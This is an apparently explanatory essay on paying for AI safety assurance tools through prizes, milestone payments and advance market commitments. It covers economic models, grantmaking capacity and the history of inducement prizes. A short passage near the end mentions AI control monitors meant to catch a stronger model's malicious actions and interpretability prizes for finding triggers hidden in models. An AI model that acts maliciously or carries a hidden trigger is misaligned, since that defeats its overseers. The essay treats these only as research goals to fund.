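# Prizes, milestone payments and advance market commitments for AI safety technologies

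## Why AI safety tools lack buyers, and two ways to pay for them

Prizes, milestone payments and advance market commitments are ways of paying for an invention once someone has delivered it. Governments and charities have used them for vaccines and self-driving vehicles, among other things. Most AI safety money still goes out as grants, before the work begins. One reason to try paying on delivery is that many of the tools that would make AI systems easier to check have few natural customers.

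A company thinking today of building a device that lets outsiders confirm what a data centre is computing would struggle to identify its first buyer. Two governments that had agreed to limit the training of powerful AI systems would want the device, and a regulator or an insurer might too, but their demand depends on agreements and rules that may never come. The data centre's operator would bear the cost and inconvenience of installing it and would learn nothing, since the operator already knows what its machines are doing. An AI developer might want to prove its good conduct, but only if somebody asks for proof.

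The device is an assurance tool, meaning a method, program or device that gives evidence about whether an AI system is safe, secure or used as claimed. The most familiar assurance tools are evaluations, which test what a system can do and how it tends to behave. Interpretability software examines a model's internal computations to find the causes of its behaviour, and audit tooling gives outside inspectors the records and access they need. Hardware verification includes the data-centre device and similar tools. Security tools protect a model against theft and tampering, or show that someone has tampered with it. Demand for these tools varies because developers have commercial reasons to evaluate their products and protect them from theft, while almost all the benefit of hardware verification goes to outsiders.

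### Who bears the cost of a failure

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so the parties to the transaction ignore it. *Safe AI Made in the EU* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2024), a policy brief from the German economic research institute ZEW, applies the idea to generative AI. Developers capture much of the value of a more capable model but bear only a fraction of the cost when its safety fails. The rest falls on others, for example through disinformation, easier access to knowledge about biochemical weapons, or small errors that spread through hospitals and courts because so many people use the same system. The brief does not estimate how large the developers' fraction is, so the size of the problem remains unclear.

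A formal model by Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, shows where in the industry the incentive is weakest. One upstream provider sells access to a language model to several competing downstream firms. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer relations, which might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The game has four steps:

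1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over an access fee.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The firms choose how much to produce, and the market sets their prices.

Safety affects a firm's cost per unit of output, which is c = a + b/N^β, where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the penalty for imperfect safety training, N is the effective amount of safety data behind the firm's model, and β governs how quickly accidents fall as data grows. N equals k + n^ρ, where k is the firm's own data, which helps only that firm, and n is the provider's data, which helps every firm. The exponent ρ, a number between 0 and 1, reflects the poorer fit of the provider's data to the firm's task.

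Competition makes the downstream firms invest more than would maximise total industry profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, so part of its gain is their loss. In Tsoy's formulas, a firm's profit responds to its own costs more strongly than total industry profit does, by a factor of (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ), where m is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With five firms and γ at 0.5, the factor is 2.33. If β is 1, each firm then aims for about 53% more safety data than the industry optimum, which counts only profit and leaves out any harm to the public.

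The provider has to recover its investment through fees, and bargaining gives it only part of the surplus. If the firms pay by subscription and still do some safety training of their own, the provider invests φ^(1/(1 − ρ)) times the industry optimum, where φ is its bargaining power. With φ and ρ both at 0.5, it invests a quarter of the optimum. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more, but one-to-one bargaining over fees gives them no way to do so. However, if the provider does so much that the firms stop their own safety training, strong competition among them can push its investment above the optimum.

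Tsoy's model covers only lower-impact errors, such as toxic output or unqualified advice, whose frequency falls predictably with more training data. It excludes catastrophic risks and has no sellers of assurance tools, so it is only indirectly relevant to the data-centre device. It shows that a supplier can underinvest even when the losses it could prevent fall on its own paying customers. In a catastrophe, most of the losses would fall on people who are neither suppliers nor customers. It seems reasonable to infer that the shortfall in investment would be larger in that case, but this inference rests on the general argument about externalities, not on Tsoy's equations.

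Rehse, Valet and Walter sort the ways governments can respond into bans, taxes and rewards. A ban keeps a product off the market until it meets a standard. Liability works like a tax, since a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. The EU's AI Act and product liability rules mostly belong to the first two groups. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* reports that four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on 12 November 2026 over the risk of losing control of AI.

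Penalties and prohibitions discourage unsafe conduct, but they do not directly pay anyone to invent tools to detect it, although a law requiring audits would create some customers. They may also depend on such tools. Tsoy's model of minimum safety standards assumes perfect enforcement through a properly designed audit, and for many AI risks nobody can yet buy a good audit. A funder can fill that gap by rewarding the tool itself, in one of two ways.

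### Push funding and pull funding

Push funding pays for research before its result is known, through grants, salaries or research contracts. A funder who wanted the data-centre device would look for engineers with a credible plan and cover their wages and equipment for two or three years. The engineers need no capital of their own. If the device does not work, or works but nobody installs it, the funder has still spent the money.

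With pull funding, the funder promises money in advance and pays only when someone delivers a stated result. The funder publishes the conditions the tool must meet and the test it must pass. It doesn't need to know which team or design is most promising. Developers bear the risk of failure and have to find money for the work in the meantime. Rehse, Valet and Walter describe this as paying for outputs rather than inputs, and propose a pull programme for safer generative AI in the EU.

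The simplest pull instrument is the inducement prize, a reward announced in advance for whoever first or best meets a stated goal. A funder might offer, say, $20 million to the first team whose device correctly reports a data centre's workload while hired attackers try to deceive it. The winner gets the money even if no data centre ever adopts the device. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the philanthropic Survival and Flourishing Fund has already announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for initiating a kind of inspection between leading AI laboratories.

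A milestone payment is a fixed sum that a funder pays when a developer completes an agreed step toward a final product. For the device, the steps might be a laboratory prototype, a version that survives the attackers, and a three-month trial in a working data centre, each with its own test and payment. A small company could use the first payment to finance the second step. The funder risks paying for a prototype that never becomes a product.

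An advance market commitment (AMC) addresses the lack of buyers with a binding promise to buy, or subsidise purchases of, a product that meets a specification and may not exist yet. Suppose data-centre operators would pay $3,000 per device, but the manufacturer needs $10,000 per device on early sales to recover its development costs. The funder promises a subsidy, called a top-up, of $7,000 per device on the first 10,000 sold, or $70 million in all. After that, the manufacturer must keep selling the device for no more than $3,000, the tail price. If no operator wants the device even at $3,000, the funder pays nothing. The best-known AMC was for pneumococcal vaccines, and there appears to be no large one for AI assurance tools.

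### How much grant money there is, and who has time to spend it

Push funding for AI safety has grown quickly. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, puts donors' total spending in 2017 at around $9 million. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. One grant, to a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, was for $160 million.

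Public money is smaller. The UK's AI Security Institute leads a fund called the Alignment Project with other governments, charities and AI companies. In its first round, the fund awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* says that OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the fund, and in February 2026 it announced a second round. The institute's page, *The Alignment Project*, now says that applications are closed and that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

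Manifund, a platform for funding AI safety projects, lists thirteen funders whose expected giving for 2026 totals roughly $1.85 billion. Many of the entries are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. The table below shows the six largest, with expected giving per staff member in the last column.

| Funder | Expected AI safety giving, 2026 | Staff (full-time equivalent) | Giving per staff member |
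|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | 75 | $13 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | 3 | $83 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | 18 | $11 million |
| Macroscopic | $100 million | 11 | $9 million |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | 12 | $8 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | 10 | $6 million |

The OpenAI Foundation's row is the least reliable because it counts only staff the foundation has publicly named for this work. Even so, the ratios help explain why some funders now say they are short of staff time rather than money. Muehlhauser (2026), who works at Coefficient Giving, makes this argument in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. A new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and when a post goes unfilled, that money usually waits another year. Creating new organisations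 takes the most time, because a grantmaker has to identify the gap, find a founder and help the project start. The gaps Muehlhauser names include specialised third-party auditors and technology for verifying agreements, a category that includes the data-centre device.

A commenter on that essay who had evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund was unconvinced. He said he could name five organisations able to absorb another $10 million, and that the fund manages with temporary evaluators who investigate for a month or two. Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation may lack money for other reasons, such as wanting a wider range of donors or falling below Coefficient's bar for extra spending, and that most of the new staff time would go into creating projects, not answering applications. Later events partly support both views. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63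 million across 115 grants in 2026 with twelve part-time recommenders, but the chief executive of the company that runs its process admitted to confusion and delayed decisions, as Manifund records. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone after simplifying its approvals, but still calls staff time its main constraint.

These sources warrant some caution, because Muehlhauser's essay is a recruitment notice and 80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient is its primary funder. By mid-October Coefficient's careers page listed no open roles. The commenter's objection seems right about established organisations, since a funder can usually give them more money without much investigation, but it is weaker for a verification device that no organisation is building yet.

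Funding may soon grow much faster than the number of people who can allocate it. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. That sum is for all causes, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring. The pledges are voluntary and revocable, and the shares fell below the offer price within days, the Swedish outlet Dagens PS reported in *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. Chen (2026) asks how exposed AI safety funding is to a collapse in the value of AI companies in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, and suspects that several existing donors already hold much of their wealth in AI.

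Pull funding would only partly relieve the shortage of grantmakers. A funder that pays for a working device does not have to find the right founder, check references or decide whether a plan is realistic. An unknown team in an unfamiliar country can collect the money on the same terms as a well-connected one. But someone still has to decide what counts as proof of a data centre's workload, which attacks the device must withstand and who will run the test. Few people can do that well, and some of them already advise grantmakers.

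## When paying for results works better than paying for research

Whether a prize or a grant buys more for the same money depends largely on what the funder knows. *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (Wright, 1983) compares patents, prizes and research contracts on this basis. A patent gives an inventor the sole right to sell an invention for a fixed period. No official has to judge which inventions are worth making, because an inventor who misjudges the market loses money, but buyers pay a monopoly price. Prizes and research contracts both avoid the monopoly price, but the sponsor of a prize has to know what the invention is worth, and the sponsor of a contract has to pick the researchers and trust them to work.

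Patents give little incentive to develop most assurance tools, since the sole right to sell a data-centre monitor is worth almost nothing when nobody has promised to buy one. That leaves funders to pay researchers either in advance or on delivery. The case for paying on delivery rests on four premises: the funder knows what it wants, does not know who can produce it, can easily check whether someone has, and cannot see how hard the researchers are working.

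### Knowing the goal

A grant can pay for something nobody has thought of yet, but a funder paying for results has to describe them first. Kremer (2001), in *Creating Markets for New Vaccines*, gives the Post-it Note and the graphical user interface as inventions that no pull programme could have ordered, because nobody could have described them adequately beforehand. A vaccine is easier to specify, since a funder can ask for one that is safe and effective, and drug regulators already judge such claims. The data-centre device is closer to a vaccine in this respect. Delaney, in *AI safety prizes*, thinks the most promising use of prizes in AI safety is for tools that verify what computers are running, because people are confident such tools would help and can specify them in technical detail.

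A funder can describe a goal precisely and still ask for less than it needs. Kremer and Williams (2010), in *Incentivizing Innovation*, observe that prizes like those of the X-Prize Foundation have spurred research but typically rewarded demonstrations rather than products people can use at scale. They suggest making payment depend on a market test, as an advance market commitment does. A good inventor may also be a poor manufacturer. Che, Iossa and Rey, in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, find that a buyer who needs both an idea and cheap production should combine a cash prize with a contract to carry out the project. The inventor should have an advantage in competing for the contract if the innovation is valuable enough, and a handicap if it is not.

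Goals in AI also go out of date. Delaney points to sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into simpler features, which attracted great interest before falling out of favor. A prize for improving them might have looked irrelevant a year later. A goal is less likely to go out of date if the funder names an outcome and leaves the method open, although such a target is hard to write.

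### Not knowing who can reach it

Suppose two teams want to build the data-centre device, and each needs $4 million. One has a 60% chance of success and the other has a 10% chance. Each team knows its own chances, but the funder cannot tell which is which. If the funder gives a grant to one of them at random, the chance of success is 35%, so each expected success costs $11.4 million.

If the funder offers an $8 million prize, the strong team expects to receive 0.6 × $8 million = $4.8 million, which covers its costs. The weak team expects $0.8 million and stays out. The funder pays only if the device works, so each success costs it $8 million.

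A grantmaker would probably do better than picking at random, though. One who identified the strong team four times out of five would get an average success rate of 50%, and the cost per success would again be $8 million. With perfect judgement, the cost would fall to $6.7 million. That is also the smallest prize the strong team would accept, but a funder that cannot tell the teams apart is unlikely to know this figure. Kremer likewise argues that paying for vaccine research in advance would cost about as much as paying on delivery if officials funded only worthwhile projects and researchers gave them their full effort. Delaney advises funding the likely winner directly when there is an obvious one.

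*Push and Pull Funding for Social Innovation*, a preliminary draft by Sayed and Snyder (2026), extends this comparison to many firms, each with its own private cost c and chance of success p. The funder pays R to every firm that enters and a further x to each one that succeeds. A firm enters if R + px is at least c. Raising R therefore attracts firms with low costs, whatever their chances, while raising x attracts firms whose costs are low relative to their chances.

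Sayed and Snyder prove that the cheapest scheme for reaching a given chance of success almost always includes some pull funding. Suppose a funder starts with grants alone. Adding a dollar to the grant R for each firm attracts new entrants with average chances, so the chance of success rises in proportion to E[p], the average of the firms' chances p. If the funder spends the same expected amount on the reward x instead, the gain is proportional to E[p²]/E[p]. This is larger whenever firms differ in p, because the reward is worth most to the firms most likely to succeed. If half the firms had a chance of 0.6 and half 0.1, the two figures would be 0.35 and 0.53. However, a large prize overpays firms that have both low costs and good chances, so in many cases the cheapest scheme also includes some push funding.

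If a funder can use only grants or only a prize, Sayed and Snyder find that grants are cheaper when it wants a very high chance of success or when there are few firms. A prize can attract the best entrants cheaply, but it has to be enormous to attract the worst. The table applies this to the two teams, assuming they split the prize if both succeed.

| What the funder offers | Chance of at least one success | Expected spending | Cost per success |
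|---|---|---|---|
| One grant at random | 35% | $4 million | $11.4 million |
| Grants to both teams | 64% | $8 million | $12.5 million |
| $8 million prize, strong team enters | 60% | $4.8 million | $8 million |
| $57.1 million prize, both teams enter | 64% | $36.6 million | $57.1 million |

A funder who needs verification hardware before a treaty deadline, and knows of only three or four groups that might build it, could reasonably give grants to all of them. Few teams may be able to build such hardware, which would weaken the case for prizes in the part of AI safety where the goal is clearest.

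The example also assumes that each team knows its own chances of success and the funder does not. If each team knew only that its chances were either 0.6 or 0.1, it would estimate them at 0.35 and would need a prize of at least $11.4 million, the same as the cost per success of a random grant. The prize would then no longer separate strong teams from weak ones. The Good Science Project's *The Case for Pull Funding at the National Institutes of Health* accordingly recommends push funding for early-stage science, where neither the public nor the researchers know much. Overconfidence does less harm to the funder. If the weak team wrongly believed its chances were good, it would enter and probably lose its own $4 million, but the funder would still pay only for a working device.

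*Push or Pull?* (Rietzke and Chen, 2019) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Sayed and Snyder about hidden ability. In its model, when ability is the only thing the funder cannot see, the funder does best by offering every researcher a pure grant. An able researcher could pretend to be mediocre and take the contract meant for a mediocre one. If that contract included a prize, the prize would be worth more to her because she is more likely to win it, so the funder would have to pay her extra to be honest. A grant avoids this problem because it is worth the same to both researchers.

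The disagreement comes from different assumptions about the funder's task. Rietzke and Chen assume that every researcher is worth funding at some level and that the funder can tailor a contract to each. Sayed and Snyder's funder makes the same offer to everyone and gains by keeping weak teams out. Their model fits a foundation inviting unknown teams to build a device, while Rietzke and Chen's fits one dividing a budget among laboratories it already intends to support.

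### Not seeing the effort

Grants are most vulnerable when the funder cannot tell what researchers are doing with the money. Kremer's example is the malaria vaccine programme that the US Agency for International Development (USAID) ran in the 1980s. It funded three teams:

- The first team's vaccine protected two of nine volunteers. In 1984 the agency announced a major breakthrough and said a vaccine should be ready within five years.
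- Expert reviewers advised against funding the second team's request for a further $2.38 million. The project director told the procurement office that they had endorsed the science, and the lead researcher moved grant money into his personal account.
- Reviewers called the third team's proposal mediocre and unrealistic. The director funded it anyway, and a grand jury later indicted its lead researcher for theft. On the day of his arrest, USAID announced another $1.65 million for his work.

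By 1986 the programme had spent over $60 million with little progress. Its director was in a relationship with the project manager at the organisation responsible for independent oversight. Kremer calls the case extreme and says many push programmes succeed. He argues more generally that people who want a grant have reason to exaggerate their prospects, and that once they have it they may spend their time on publications or the next application instead of work that brings little scientific recognition, such as figuring out how to manufacture enough vaccine for a trial.

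A prize gives researchers a reason to do the dull work, but grants can too. Gallini and Scotchmer note that someone who takes a grant and produces nothing will struggle to get another, so a series of grants works rather like a series of prizes. This suits academics who expect to apply for money throughout their careers, but it should work less well for a company formed to build one device.

Rietzke and Chen show that a grant can also encourage effort indirectly. In their model, the chance of success is θyρ(x), where θ is the researcher's ability, y is her unseen effort, x is investment the funder can verify, such as equipment, and ρ(x) rises with that investment. If she succeeds, she receives π in profit or personal satisfaction, plus a prize v if there is one. Her effort rises with θρ(x)(π + v). A grant that requires her to buy better equipment raises ρ(x), which makes each hour of work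 more productive, so she works harder. When the funder can observe neither ability nor effort, the best contracts always include a prize for the most able researchers but may offer the less able only a grant.

This indirect effect requires π to be above zero, because equipment will not make a researcher work if success brings her nothing. In Rietzke and Chen's formulas, the group for whom a pure grant is best disappears as π approaches zero. π is close to zero for a company with no customers for its assurance tool, but higher for a non-profit whose staff joined because they want the tool to exist. Hidden effort therefore seems a better reason to offer prizes to companies than to committed safety researchers.

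### Checking the result

Paying for results assumes that they are easy to check, which isn't true when judging an answer takes as much skill as producing it. Delaney contrasts mathematical proofs, which are often far easier to verify than to find, with policy work, where recognising a good idea may be harder than having one.

A test costs the funder money even when the entrant fails. If the strong team submits a device whether or not it works, the funder gets an average of six successes from every ten tests. The prize saves $3.4 million per success compared with a random grant, so a test costing more than about $2.1 million would wipe out the saving. Hired attackers and time in a working data centre could plausibly cost that much. But a funder that gives grants also needs to know whether the device works before anyone relies on it, so a prize adds only the cost of making the test strict enough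 to settle who gets the money.

### Who carries the risk and finds the cash

With an $8 million prize, the strong team has a 60% chance of gaining $4 million and a 40% chance of losing $4 million. A large foundation could easily absorb that loss, but a small research group might have to close. Push funding places the risk on the funder. Kremer counts this as an advantage to the extent that a firm's shareholders cannot spread the risk across other investments.

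The team also needs $4 million long before any prize arrives. If financing adds more than 20% to its costs, the $8 million prize no longer covers them, and the funder has to offer more. Once the team's capital costs 71% more than the funder's over the whole project, the smallest prize that will attract it is 4 × 1.71 ÷ 0.6 = $11.4 million, and the prize loses its advantage over a random grant. If the team spends everything at the start and waits three years for the prize, a difference of about 20% a year adds up to that 71%.

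Kremer replies that researchers with good prospects can find investors, as biotechnology companies do, if the reward is large enough. But this money is expensive, because investors who may lose everything want a high return. A non-profit may also have no shares to sell, and investors unfamiliar with assurance tools may not believe the funder will pay.

Combining upfront funding with a prize deals with the problem better. Suppose the funder pays $3 million in advance to any team that commits to spending $4 million, plus a prize for success. The strong team then has to raise only $1 million, which costs it $1.71 million at the same high cost of finance, so a $2.9 million prize is enough to attract it. The funder expects to spend $4.7 million for a 60% chance of success, or $7.9 million per success. The weak team still stays out, because raising its $1 million also costs $1.71 million and its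 chance at the prize is worth only $0.29 million.

This depends on the team spending the full $4 million. Anyone who could pocket the advance would want to enter, so the funder has to check receipts as it would with a grant. Sayed and Snyder leave capital shortages and embezzlement out of their main model, but note that the first makes pull funding less attractive and the second raises the effective cost of push funding.

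Pull funding also causes cash problems for the funder. The Center for Global Development's *Case for More Pull Financing* lists three reasons funders avoid it: they cannot tell when they will have to pay, they worry that the innovation will never appear, and they usually have to make a large, firm commitment upfront.

### Duplication, secrecy and lost talent

Rival teams often repeat one another's work. Suppose the example included a second strong team, also with a 60% chance of success and costs of $4 million. If the teams' chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds rises from 60% to 84%, while research spending doubles to $8 million. Each team would win 42% of the prize on average, because they split it if both succeed. With an $8 million prize, neither would enter if it expected the other to. The prize has to reach about $9.5 million before both find it worthwhile.

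The second team adds 24 percentage points to the chance of success for $4 million, so it is worth having if a working device is worth more than $16.7 million to society. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* argues more generally that parallel projects need not be wasteful, because nobody knows in advance which will succeed. The benefit is smaller when rivals follow similar approaches. If both teams used the same design and always succeeded or failed together, the chance of success would stay at 60% and the second $4 million would be wasted.

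A single grantmaker could prevent some of this duplication, although Kremer warns that one mistaken decision-maker could then block progress altogether. Grants also would not necessarily do better with the same money. If the funder gave $4 million each to two teams chosen at random from the two strong teams and the weak one, the chance of success would average 71%. The $9.5 million prize has the same expected cost of $8 million and an 84% chance of success.

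Sharing one prize between successful teams also reduces the money a funder must set aside. To give the two strong teams the same incentive with separate prizes, the funder would have to promise each team $6.7 million and reserve $13.3 million in case both succeeded. A shared prize requires a reserve of only $9.5 million. Sayed and Snyder prove that a single shared pot always requires the smallest reserve.

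Competition also gives teams a reason to hide what they learn. Kremer considers this a strong reason to fund basic research through grants, since the main purpose of such research is to inform other researchers, and academics gain by publishing quickly. Secrecy could be especially harmful when the product is a security tool. If one team finds that attackers can defeat a common type of sensor, every other team using it ought to know. Delaney suggests smaller prizes for partial results, and even for promising failures, on condition that the winners share their findings. This seems a good solution for discoveries that are useful on their own, such as a new attack. It seems less suited to the last piece of a nearly finished device, because a team would share that only if the partial prize exceeded what it expected to lose by helping its rivals.

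Delaney also worries that a large prize could draw people away from more important work. How much this matters depends on where the entrants come from. Engineers who leave an advertising company to build a verification device add to the total amount of safety work, but those who leave another safety team may not. Delaney credits the autonomous vehicle challenges run by DARPA, a US military research agency, with bringing varied talent into that field. A prize that is hard to enter without specialist knowledge is more likely to attract people who already work on AI safety. A funder can respond by offering prizes only for results that matter more than what the likely entrants are doing now, but this again requires knowing the field well.

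### Which safety work fits

The economists Maurer and Scotchmer argue that ways of funding research can be compared only within a particular kind of creative work, and AI safety includes several kinds. Hardware verification comes closest to meeting all four conditions that favour paying for results. The funder can specify what the device must report and which attacks it must withstand, the best design is uncertain, a test can settle most disputes, and companies may need a commercial reason to try. The main doubts are that few teams can do the work and that the equipment is expensive, which are both reasons to combine a prize with upfront funding. Some security tools are similar, although Delaney considers public prizes a poor fit for sensitive subjects.

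AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from a system that is trying to cause it, is a weaker but still plausible candidate. Delaney's example is a monitor, built from a weak model, that must catch a stronger model's malicious actions with a minimum reliability and limited computing power. A funder could test such a monitor directly, and many more teams could afford to enter because they would not need a hardware factory. But the funder could not easily test whether the monitor would work as well on a real future system as on the one in the contest.

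Paying for results suits some interpretability work, such as finding a trigger that someone has deliberately hidden in a model, because the task is clear and the answer is known. It is harder to pay for an explanation of why a model behaves as it does, because usually nobody has the correct explanation to compare it with. Delaney is pessimistic about specifying what would count as solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He considers a prize of perhaps billions of dollars, awarded only if a diverse panel of researchers agreed with great confidence that someone had solved it. But he expects progress to come through many small improvements, which a single prize at the end would reward badly.

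Open-ended conceptual research meets almost none of the conditions that favor paying for results. A researcher studying what it would mean for an AI system to accept correction willingly may end up replacing the question, so the funder could not have described the answer in advance. She has little idea of her own chances, so a prize would not sort good projects from bad ones. Judging the result would take experts about as skilled as she is, and they might still disagree. Her unfinished ideas would be useful to others, but a contest would give her a reason to keep them to herself. The funder still has trouble seeing how hard she works, but the prospect of another grant already gives her a reason to work hard.

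## Inducement prizes: how they work and what their record shows

The sponsor of an inducement prize announces the goal in advance, whereas a retroactive prize, such as a Nobel, honours work already done. The UK government's *Smart Data Challenge Prize literature review* calls these challenge prizes and recognition prizes. A retroactive prize can still encourage work if people expect similar prizes in future, but it doesn't tell them what to build. Inducement prizes made up 78% of the money in large prizes in 2007, according to the think tank Rethink Priorities. In 2010 the US Congress gave every federal agency the power to offer them. They are still rare compared with grants and contracts, as Karim Lakhani of Harvard told the workshop that led to the National Academies' *The Role of Inducement Prizes* (2020).

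Unlike a patent, a prize pays whether or not people buy the invention. Sponsors often let entrants keep their patents, so many inventors can benefit from both. For this reason, Burstein and Murray, in *Governing Innovation Prizes* (2014), regard prizes as mostly complementing patents in practice. Galasso, Virag and Mitchell (2017), in *A Theory of Grand Innovation Prizes*, reach a similar conclusion with a formal model. Patent races tend to favour speed over quality, and a prize can correct that.

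Under an ordinary procurement contract, the buyer picks a supplier, who must then deliver a product. A prize contestant, however, can quit at any time without owing the sponsor anything, and the sponsor may pay the winner without receiving a usable product.

### First to the goal, or best by a date

A first-past-the-post prize goes to the first team to reach a set level of performance, however long that takes. For the data-centre device, the sponsor might pay the first team to detect 99% of hidden training runs. A best-entry prize goes to the team that performs best on a set date, so the sponsor would pay whichever team detected the most hidden runs on, say, 1 June.

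Awarding the prize to the first team to reach a set threshold rewards speed and protects the sponsor from paying for a poor device, but the sponsor has to guess the right threshold. If 99% is out of reach, nobody wins, and if it is easy, the winner has no reason to aim for 99.9%. Awarding the prize to the best device at a deadline gives teams a reason to keep improving until then, but the sponsor may have to pay for the best of several useless devices unless it also sets a minimum standard.

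Many sponsors combine the two. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for film recommendations 10% more accurate than its own. Once a team passed that threshold in 2009, rivals had 30 days to submit something better, and the best entry at the end won.

### Four famous prizes

In the early eighteenth century, sailors could work out their latitude from the sun but had no reliable way to find their longitude. The Longitude Act of 1714 offered £10,000 for a method accurate to within one degree on a voyage from Britain to the West Indies, £15,000 for two-thirds of a degree and £20,000 for half a degree. One approach was to carry a clock set to home time and compare it with local time. The Earth turns one degree every four minutes, so to win the top reward the clock could be off by at most two minutes after about six weeks at sea, or roughly three seconds a day.

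John Harrison, a carpenter and self-taught clockmaker, spent decades on the problem. The Board of Longitude, which administered the Act, gave him advances from 1737 onwards, so even this prize included some push funding. On a voyage to Barbados in 1764, his fourth timekeeper was wrong by about 39 seconds, a third of the permitted error.

The Act also required a method to be practicable and useful at sea, and the commissioners doubted that a single finely made watch qualified. In 1765 Parliament changed the terms so that Harrison would get half the reward for explaining his design and the rest once other makers could reproduce it. He received £10,000 for the explanation, quarrelled with the Board for years, and got a further £8,750 from Parliament in 1773, when he was 80. The Board never awarded anyone the full prize. It was right to ask whether the watch could be copied, since the navy needed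 hundreds of timekeepers, but it should have decided whether to require this before Harrison did the work.

The Ansari XPRIZE offered $10 million to the first privately funded team to fly a craft able to carry three people to an altitude of 100 km, twice within two weeks. The XPRIZE Foundation, a US non-profit that runs such contests, announced it in 1996. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) reports that 26 teams entered and together spent more than $100 million. SpaceShipOne won in October 2004. Its backer, the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, had reportedly spent about $25 million on it. Virgin Galactic licensed the technology but did not fly paying passengers to space until 2023, almost two decades after the winning flight.

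In March 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for the fastest self-driving vehicle to complete a 142-mile desert course within ten hours. Fifteen vehicles started, and none got further than about seven miles. DARPA awarded no prize and offered $2 million for a second race, over 132 miles, in October 2005. The number of teams applying rose from 106 to 195, and 23 vehicles reached the final. Five finished the course, four of them within the time limit. Stanford's car won in just under seven hours.

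Several people from the leading teams went on to start Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo. But DARPA had been funding research on autonomous vehicles since the 1980s, including at Carnegie Mellon University, whose cars came second and third in 2005. The contests probably sped up this work and brought new people into the field, but nobody can say how long the same progress would have taken with more grants instead.

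The Google Lunar XPRIZE had the largest purse of the four in cash terms, $30 million. Most of it was for the first private team to land a craft on the Moon, move it 500 metres and send back high-definition video. XPRIZE announced the contest in 2007 and paid teams $5.25 million in 2015 for hardware they had tested on the ground. It extended the deadline repeatedly, finally to March 2018, but none of the five remaining finalists launched in time and the main prizes expired. Some teams continued without the prize money. SpaceIL's lander crashed on the Moon in 2019 and one from ispace crashed in 2023, while Astrobotic's first lander failed to reach the surface in 2024.

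Khan, a historian of innovation, warns in *Inventing Prizes* that the longitude prize and other famous examples may be misleading case studies. People remember prizes because something dramatic happened, so the famous ones are a poor guide to how the next prize will turn out.

### Money attracted per prize dollar

Advocates of prizes often point out that teams spend several times the prize money. The table shows the commonly cited figures for three XPRIZE contests, the last of which offered $100 million for removing carbon dioxide from the air or oceans.

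| Contest | Purse | Money teams reportedly spent or raised | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari | $10 million | Over $100 million | 10 to 1 | Won in 2004 |
| Google Lunar | $30 million | $300 million to $420 million | 10 or 14 to 1 | Expired in 2018 |
| Carbon Removal | $100 million | $3.3 billion | 33 to 1 | Won in 2025 |

The sums are plausible, but they do not all measure the same thing. The Ansari figure is what teams spent, while the carbon figure is all the capital that participating companies raised during the contest. Over the same period, the US government increased its tax credit for capturing carbon dioxide from the air, and large companies promised to buy carbon removal. Both gave investors good reasons to fund these companies regardless of the prize.

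The ratio is also a weak indicator of success. The lunar contest did at least as well on this measure as the Ansari contest, although nobody won it. The lunar contest would look even better if the ratio counted only the money XPRIZE paid out.

More importantly, the purse alone cannot explain a high ratio of spending to prize money. Suppose ten equally good teams compete for $10 million. Each has a one-in-ten chance of winning, so a team that cares only about the money and judges its chances correctly will spend at most $1 million, and all ten together will spend at most $10 million. The Ansari teams spent at least $90 million more than that. They either were too optimistic or wanted something besides the purse, such as publicity or a future business.

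Fiona Murray of MIT and her colleagues studied the Progressive Automotive XPRIZE, which offered $10 million for cars that could travel more than 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol and be manufactured at scale. They interviewed the teams and organisers, watched the main events and ran repeated surveys. According to MIT News' *Using prizes to spur innovation* (2012), 111 teams entered 136 vehicles, mostly using their own money or that of family and friends. Together they spent far more than the prize money, and three teams each spent more than they could have won. Many entered for publicity, new markets or fun, and said that winning was not a significant reason.

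Prizes for assurance tools may attract less private money, because a data-centre monitor may offer neither the television coverage nor the prospect of later sales that a rocket or an efficient car does. Private spending of ten times the prize is therefore unlikely, and a funder should assume that the purse has to cover most of the teams' costs and risk.

Even accurate spending figures would not show additionality, the share of a result that would not have happened, or not as soon, without the payment. If the Ansari teams would have spent $80 million on similar craft anyway, the prize attracted only $20 million, or $2 for each dollar of the purse. If they would have spent $95 million anyway, it attracted 50 cents per dollar. Spending is also a cost, and a high ratio of spending to purse can result from waste, as when ten teams each spend $10 million on the same bad design and invent nothing.

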